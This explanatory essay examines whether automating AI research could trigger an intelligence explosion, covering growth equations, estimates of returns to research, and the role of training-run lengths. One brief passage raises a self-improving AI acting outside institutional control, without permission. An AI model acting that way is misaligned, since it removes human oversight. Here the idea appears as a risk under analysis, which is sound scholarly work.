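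In his October essay, Naam considers whether a company could overcome diminishing returns by running millions of AI agents at once. He concludes that extra agents can solve many problems sooner but do much less to help a group solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly with more agents and may stop altogether. He concedes there is less experimental data than he would like.

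Naam doubts whether copies of today's models could make breakthroughs repeatedly. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is some evidence against his view, because many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. But it is only one success, and it does not show how much the number of agents contributed.

### Whether the axes decide the result

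Curves with diminishing returns can lead to very different futures, depending on how fast the returns diminish. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, works through a case based on chess, with the same logarithmic returns as in the argument for a fizzle. Suppose that machine intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

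dI/dt ∝ log I

After a long time T, intelligence will have grown roughly like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. When T increases tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, intelligence increases about 15-fold. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential. The blog's author finds it very plausible that designing machines resembles chess in this way but says nobody can know for sure.

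Intelligence has no natural unit, so the same models' progress can look flattening, steady or exponential depending on what is plotted. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds ten points to a test score, that computing power grows tenfold every two years, and that every ten points doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish. The score flattens sharply when plotted against computing power, but it forms a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, and also against time, where it rises by five points a year. Task length grows exponentially over time.

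Naam's graphs of agent swarms also depend on a choice of scale. They plot the gain in ability against the number of agents, and one unit is the amount each curve gains between one agent and ten. On that scale, a logarithmic curve reaches 9 units at a billion agents, while a square-root curve reaches about 14,600. The scale is fair for comparing the shapes of curves, but it doesn't show how large the first gain was. It also makes the result at a billion agents depend almost entirely on which curve someone fits to experiments with far fewer agents.

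An objection in the comments on a LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, is that test designers unintentionally choose the shape of the curve. They release tests on which current models score poorly, and each improvement on a fixed test leaves less room for the next, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. A defence in the same comments is that a logarithmic scale for computing power gives the simplest description, because the curves for different tests then have about the same shape and width.

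Simplicity is a good reason to choose a scale for describing test results, but it doesn't show that the scale measures what matters for an intelligence explosion, which is whether each improvement shortens the time needed to find the next. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is about that feedback, so redrawing a graph on a different scale doesn't refute it. But anyone who makes such an estimate has to decide how much extra research a given gain in ability makes possible, and the choice of scale can easily affect the answer.

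Returns can also improve when AI gets good at a whole kind of work. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel says that in both fields, people can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. He is right that small experiments are often easy to score, but this is less clear for the largest and most important ones, which companies can afford to run only a few times.

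### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on what happens after a model exists. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects treating AI as something like a separate species. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which both transformed societies, not that its effects will be small. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

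*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these with legal research. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and the adoption of that tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology.

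A company can train a better model in months, but a hospital or court may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. As evidence of this lag, the publisher O'Reilly quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On a typical day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both groups already had access to these better models. But changing an app is much easier than reorganising a hospital, so this kind of lag could also disappear quickly.

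Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement has become more cautious. O'Reilly quotes an earlier statement that its arrival would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

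In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work it had automated, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied that they were conflating several different things. People can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and can automate every task without automating the whole process. Automating the process may not speed up progress, and faster progress need not lead to an explosion.

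Narayanan used software engineering as his precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all of the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point. They ship software moderately faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects the same in other fields because AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

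He also points to what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere rely on similar models and their ideas converge.

The software example is good evidence that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up the whole process. It is weaker evidence about what happens if AI learns to do the work between tasks. Narayanan accepts that AI's current weaknesses in creativity and judgement might soon disappear. He also wants people to remain a bottleneck, because that keeps them in control. He thinks regulators should pay particular attention to closed-loop self-improvement. If companies could choose to remove the bottleneck, its existence today does not show that it will last.

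### Slow research and slow absorption

People who expect gradual change often claim both that AI research will not accelerate much and that the world will absorb the results slowly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) similarly divides the opposing view into imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world.

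Naam's evidence is mostly about the pace of research, while Narayanan's strongest evidence is about how quickly people adopt new technology. That evidence applies poorly to AI research, where the barriers to adoption are unusually low. An AI company does not need to persuade customers or get a licence before it uses a new model in its own laboratory. Its staff know the technology well and have a strong incentive to reorganise their work around it. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how quickly such a company could speed up its own research.

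Diminishing returns in research are equally weak evidence that the world will have time to adjust. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. Institutions that need decades to adapt could fall far behind even if AI just kept improving at its present rate.

The case for gradual progress can also rest solely on how slowly society absorbs AI. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes diminishing returns within the current approach to AI, but allows that self-improving systems might escape them by finding new approaches. It expects a version of this in the coming decade, at first through researchers working with increasingly capable agents. Its wider argument is that frictions slow change outside the laboratory, which does not depend on how far AI's abilities eventually go.

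Those frictions matter less if an AI can act without going through existing institutions. In 2008, Yudkowsky agreed that governments and bureaucracies hold back economic growth, but he thought a self-improving AI would have nothing similar slowing it from within. Slow adoption could give people years to adjust to AI products even after a rapid takeoff inside one company, but it would not protect them from a system that could act without customers, licences or permission.

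## The case that automated AI research turns years into months

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because he thought an AI would cross a threshold. Other researchers think takeoff could be fast even if every improvement is ordinary. In their view, AI has to become good enough to replace AI researchers, but no program has to rewrite itself or understand its own architecture.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan, Winter and colleagues restated it with newer evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That paper's 22 coauthors include Eth and Davidson. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Olson's Axios report, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026).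 Their participation shows that people inside the companies take the possibility seriously, but the argument depends on a growth model and a small number of measurements.

Both works focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. Each round of improvement can be much faster in software than in hardware, because better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

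### The loop

1. AI becomes able to do every task in AI research, and a company runs many copies of it.
2. The copies find ways to improve AI software.
3. The better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. This larger workforce finds further improvements.

The automated workforce could be far larger from the start than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a figure ten times lower or higher.

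This assumes that an AI with expert ability would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson point out in the Forethought report that the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software made them more efficient.

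A sudden increase in researchers would speed up progress once, but an explosion would require progress to keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson think that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. Progress would keep accelerating after that only if the workforce grew faster than improvements became harder to find.

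They illustrate this with AIs that each write one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs instead of one. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

| AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
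| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both versions. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months.

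### The growth equation

Models of this loop usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, and Ȧ is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

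λ accounts for duplicated effort. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But people who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ should be below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%.

β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

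Ȧ/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.4, a fixed team of human researchers would make slower and slower progress in percentage terms, because each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 76% of its previous level.

Full automation means that L no longer stays fixed. If AI does all of the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it:

L = CA

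Putting this into the first equation gives

Ȧ = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δC^λ A^(λ−β). With the stock of chips fixed, A is the only part that changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, growth is steadily exponential.

Researchers usually write this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Since β is positive, this ratio and the exponent 1+λ−β are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Ord uses r for the exponent, so his values of r are not comparable with the estimates below. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

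For software to keep improving at a steady rate, research labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time A doubles. When research is automated, each doubling of A also doubles the labour. At r = 1.5 the required factor is only 1.59, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.7 it is 2.7, so progress slows down.

### Whether progress accelerates, and how quickly

Two cases with the same r can progress at quite different speeds. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

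| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total for all doublings, if the first takes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 15 |

The last column gives the total time for an endless series of doublings, each faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the whole series takes just under four years in the first case and about seven and a half in the second. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ−β determines how quickly.

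Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first AI able to automate research will already be close to those limits. They see no reason to think humans are the most intelligent beings possible, and they expect training such an AI to take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. That gap suggests learning could become more efficient, but nobody has measured by how much.

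Their examples of growth after automation leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1, so r alone fixes the speed. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the second case, the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year, so a value of r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration but still allows a year of very rapid change.

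### Measuring r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so all estimates of r come from research by people. These estimates compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is about 1.5.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, contains early estimates for three areas of AI and two kinds of general problem-solving software. The two kinds are linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints, and SAT solvers, which search for ways to satisfy logical conditions.

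| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Chess has the best data of the five and the lowest estimate. Chess programs' playing strength has been recorded over time, whereas some other areas have only an average rate of progress. But chess engines resemble today's leading AI less than computer vision does, and *Estimating Idea Production* calls even the chess evidence weak because the method cannot separate cause from effect.

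Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from the number of published papers. They measured the results of that effort using existing estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

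Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1. If the growth model is right and nothing else holds research back, these estimates make acceleration more likely than not in each field.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are poor. Ideas move between fields, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved language models. For example, the standard design for these models uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. But if the count included every vision paper, most of the added papers would have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

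Growth in computing power may have made the estimates too high. AI companies were acquiring chips rapidly over the same years, and some new methods work well only in very large models. If more chips made part of the progress possible, an estimate that credits all of it to researchers overstates what they could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Other omissions lower the estimates. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it better tools.

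Ho and Whitfill also measured effort differently, using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Total effort, weighted by their shares of the research budget (roughly two-thirds and one-third), grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. This puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. But the calculation leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true r is higher.

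Eth and Davidson tried to allow for these problems in 2025. They first guessed that r was between 1 and 4, after adding improvements that the measurements miss, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing. Ho and Whitfill's simple correction for fixed computing power is larger and puts all of their estimates below 1. However, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two reasonable ways of modelling how far labour can replace computing power.

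The available measurements therefore do not rule out an explosion, but they do not establish that r is above 1 either. The estimates also share methods and weaknesses, so several values above 1 in different fields are weaker evidence than as many independent measurements would be.

### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues project that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed near the published estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They reach this result in four steps:

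1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes growth 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. About 8.5 doublings make growth ten times as fast.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months.

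The arithmetic is right, but the first step is doubtful. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated effort should keep the gain below twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But a reliable ratio would not be enough, because the projection depends on the difference between λ and β.

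The fitted λ of 1.40 implies unrealistically fast progress when the workforce grows enormously. If automation took a company from thousands of researchers to millions, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast, and software that now doubles every 4.5 months would double every 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues make no such prediction and warn that the model may fail with extremely large amounts of labour. Economists have tested the model on growth of a few percent a year.

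The next table keeps their ratio, r = 1.39, but uses lower, more plausible values of λ. It shows the time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast as today. One column starts from today's pace, as Chan and colleagues do. The other assumes automation immediately shortens the doubling time to one month, the faster end of Eth and Davidson's guess.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months | Months, if the first doubling takes 1 month |
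| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 37 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 94% | 72 | 10 |

With the same r, the wait from today's pace ranges from under a year and a half to six years. The longer waits also require r to stay above 1 for much longer. At λ = 1.40, software would have to become about 370 times better before growth was ten times as fast. At λ = 0.6, it would have to become nearly a million times better, and it could easily reach a limit first.

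The initial jump matters more than the choice of λ. If millions of automated researchers quickly cut the doubling time to a month, progress reaches ten times today's pace within a year in every row. Estimates of r don't directly measure the size of that jump, which depends on how useful the first automated researchers are and on what research needs besides labour.

These intervals all begin at full automation, which had not happened when Chan and colleagues wrote, though companies were reporting rapid progress towards it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same kind of growth model to estimate the loop's strength while people still do part of the work. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that the loop would sustain an acceleration if each extra point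 on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9%, and they think it is rising.

The required gain depends on r. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which at 9% a point makes research about 1.5 times as productive. If r is 1, keeping up the pace takes twice as much effort, so the loop falls short. If r is 1.9, it takes only 1.44 times as much, so the loop would already sustain itself. Naam estimates that the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues put the shortfall at less than a factor of two. But r is uncertain enough that there may be no shortfall.

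### More workers, not smarter ones

In the growth equation, better software produces more research labour. The substitution L = CA is exact if A measures how efficiently the software runs an AI of fixed ability, since doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same hardware. The model then describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays the same. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

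Most measurements of AI software instead track how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. A company can use savings in training to build a more capable model rather than run more copies of the old one. To fit this into the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Because of this assumption, which they call "potentially questionable", their estimate may not match the r in the equation.

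Intelligence could make the loop stronger than the equation suggests. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may never produce what one brilliant researcher can, so a gain in ability may be worth more than a proportional gain in numbers. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. But they add that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

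Ord regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because an automated workforce could work on intelligence instead of efficiency whenever that would help more. This is reasonable if the labour explosion happens as described, but the bound may not hold if other parts of the model are wrong, for example if r is below 1 or research needs more than labour.

The model also can't be used to predict when superintelligence would arrive. When growth reaches ten times today's pace in Chan and colleagues' projection, software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. If a company used all of this gain to run more AI researchers, it would have 370 times as many, each about as capable as before. Reaching superintelligence would require using some of the gain to make the researchers more capable, and the equation doesn't specify how much capability a given gain in efficiency would produce.

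Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that becomes much better at finding efficient algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, but improves more slowly at other valuable work. Finding better algorithms is enough to keep the self-improvement loop going, so research inside a company could accelerate sharply while the AI remained well short of superintelligence in fields such as medicine or management.

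## How short each round of improvement can become

In the growth equation, a better algorithm enlarges the research workforce as soon as someone finds it, and any r above 1 makes growth infinite at a definite date. In practice, a company needs time to build each discovery into an AI before that AI can help with the next one. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who doubt it disagree partly about how short that time can become.

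### Loops that speed themselves up

Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips, and that AIs then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. It also makes the AI designers twice as fast, so they finish the second in one year, the third in six months and the fourth in three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computing speed is infinite. Almost all of the doublings fall in the last few days. The tenth takes 34 hours, the twentieth two minutes and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second, in which time a factory would have to start producing a new generation of chips.

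Ord credits this toy model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The series itself comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes alongside Solomonoff's argument. The equations in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) are smoother. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If c is the size of the whole community (1 at the start), x is the computing power a dollar buys and R is spending, then

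dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

where a is set so that c = 1 gives the four-year halving. Spending adds researchers, and researchers make the next ones cheaper. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy a second community as large as the human one, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending it takes about 21 years, less than five times as long.

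Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have broken down. His forecast relied only on a hundredfold increase in about 11 years, at a tenth of the higher spending. He thought that would be disruptive enough, and compared it to a century of inventions, from relativity to large digital computers, arriving in a single year. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in 1998 that the series only illustrated positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

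Chalmers separates this "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He also combines them, with each generation of machines twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. If the first generation took two years, ten generations would take just under four years and produce machines about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. Without the increase in speed, the same gain would take twenty years.

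The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) examines how strong the feedback between computers and knowledge must be to make growth infinite. In the paper, computers produce knowledge, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. Growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but becomes infinite at a finite date if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. The second case could occur if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers. Moravec had expected tame growth between these two cases and was surprised to find the threshold for infinite growth there.

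### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) includes a law that lies in this gap. The table compares it with the two more familiar kinds of growth. All three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate.

| Growth law | At time 0.5 | At time 0.9 | At time 1 | At time 2 | At time 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
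| Ȧ = A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Ȧ = A(1 + log A) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 595 | 194 million |
| Ȧ = A² | 2 | 10 | infinite | – | – |

The first law is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Under the second, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but A is finite at every date. This second law is Ord's Ȧ = A log A in different units. The third law has a mathematical singularity at time 1.

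To find out whether a law Ȧ = f(A) leads to a singularity, Ord adds up the time the climb takes. A small gain dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If A grows at a rate of A², starting from 1, it becomes infinite at time 1. Under the middle law, where the rate is A(1 + log A), the time needed to reach A is log(1 + log A). This time increases without limit as A grows, so A never becomes infinite. But it increases so slowly that A would have a million digits before time 15.

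Economists' models usually make Ȧ proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 gives a singularity, so these models can't produce the middle kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Ord suggests it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that duplicated effort could easily upset this balance. The middle kind becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each round takes.

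### Why the rounds have to shrink

When a microphone picks up its own speaker, the sound has to cross the room before the system can amplify it again. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. People barely notice steps that short, so a smooth curve describes the resulting howl well enough. The steps in AI development can last months or years, and Ord argues that a smooth curve hides something important in that case.

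He calls the time needed for one full round of improvement the generation time. If Tₙ is the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, his theorem is:

A(t) has a mathematical singularity if and only if Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

For A to pass every level by a fixed date, the times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, and their gains must add up without limit. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many rounds can't take A past a fixed ceiling. The two conditions together are sufficient, because infinitely many rounds then finish by a fixed date and their gains have no limit.

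A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains are. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round takes a year and squares it. A becomes 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has 309 digits but is still finite. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero. The fourth round contains eight doublings, or one every six and a half weeks, and the fifth contains sixteen. Shrinking doubling times therefore don't show that growth will become infinite in a finite time.

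Extra gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two loops:

- In one, round n takes 1/n of the time of the first round and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. The times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite total, so there is no singularity.
- In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. The times have a finite total and the gains do not, so there is a singularity.

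If the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, then in the loop without a singularity A passes a 600-digit number in just over two years. In the loop with a singularity, A gains only about 70 in the first fifty years and reaches infinity after a century. So knowing whether growth would become infinite helps little in judging how dangerous it would be within the lifetimes of people now alive. Ord similarly argues that if automation simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without any change in the shape of the curve.

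Generation time also matters for the projection that progress would become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, and the ninth takes about 15 days. If every round still required a three-month training run, each new model would have to be about 64 times better than the last to keep up that pace. The theorem allows this, but progress would come in a few enormous steps. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate ability.

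### A floor of three months

Suppose the rounds in the chip series can't become shorter than three months. The first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later round takes 3. After 45 months, four doublings have made the system 16 times better. From then on it doubles four times a year, so it improves sixteenfold a year. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, this system is 32 times better than at the start. Two years later it is about 8,200 times better.

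The same calculation with other floors gives very different speeds:

| Shortest possible round | Yearly growth at the floor | Time until about a million times better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 21 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 12 years |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 7¾ years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | just over 5 years |
| None | no limit | just under 4 years |

All of these except the last are exponential in the long run. Compared with no floor, a one-month floor delays the millionfold improvement by little more than a year, while a twelve-month floor delays it by 17 years. Whether people would have time to respond therefore depends on how long the floor is.

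The table assumes that each round at the floor still doubles ability. Ord finds a constant proportional gain quite plausible, and expects an explosion to go through phases. Progress would first be exponential at the speed of human research. Automation would then shorten the rounds, making growth faster than exponential until the rounds stopped getting shorter. Growth would then be exponential again, at machine speed, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

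### What sets the floor

An AI can already redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But Ord doubts that a model could improve indefinitely this way, because the model itself stays the same and the scaffold contributes only a small part of its research ability. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades.

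The chip series is therefore a poor guide to the loops that matter most now. Its rounds depend on factories, and larger builds take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates, as a best guess, that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year of lead time. A software intelligence explosion avoids this delay because it runs on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

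For software, the longest unavoidable wait seems to be the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months were not worthwhile, and that companies would reach that limit around 2027.

The reason for that limit suggests that runs would get shorter during an explosion. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. In a simple version of the argument, the stock of chips is fixed, training efficiency doubles every d months, and each run keeps the algorithms it started with. The run that achieves the most by a given date then lasts d/ln 2, or about 1.44d months. That is six and a half months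 if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and about three weeks if it doubles every 15 days. Three months therefore reflects current practice, and nobody has shown that it is the minimum.

A hard lower limit on the length of each round would have to come from work that more researchers or better algorithms can't speed up. Chan and colleagues observe that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait for it, however many copies of an AI are available to help.

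### Ways around the training run

One workaround is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Cutting a three-month run to one day would use up about six and a half doublings of efficiency.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimated how much this trade slows acceleration. His central guess was that, without retraining, software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are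 needed.

Davidson's numerical model gave a much longer delay. It starts with an AI that has just automated all AI research after a 100-day training run, while software is doubling about every month. Under one set of assumptions, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, software with retraining reaches infinity after 10 months. He concluded that an explosion within 10 months was unlikely unless training runs had already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining turned out to be large.

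The two estimates differ because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as automation advances, while the second starts with a long run and very fast progress. Retraining would be a greater obstacle if full automation arrived suddenly.

Neither estimate sets a minimum generation time. The first assumes that a company can keep shortening its training runs by spreading the work across more chips. In the numerical model, the company trains one system continuously and adds better algorithms as it finds them, so there is no fixed wait between rounds. Davidson showed that progress can keep accelerating despite long training runs if the runs can keep getting shorter, but Ord doubts that they can shrink indefinitely. If generation time had a minimum, growth in Forethought's model would never become infinite, but it could still keep accelerating because each round would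 bring a larger gain than the last.

Another workaround is to keep improving a model after its main training, for example by giving it more practice or better tools. A company can use these gains almost at once. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go. If the gains run out each time, the company eventually has to train a new model, and the slower loop again limits how fast it can improve.

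### What becomes infinite, and where growth stops

Ord's theorem requires ability to be measured by a number A, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. A chess program's Elo rating, for example, is essentially the logarithm of its playing strength, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in strength. Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too.

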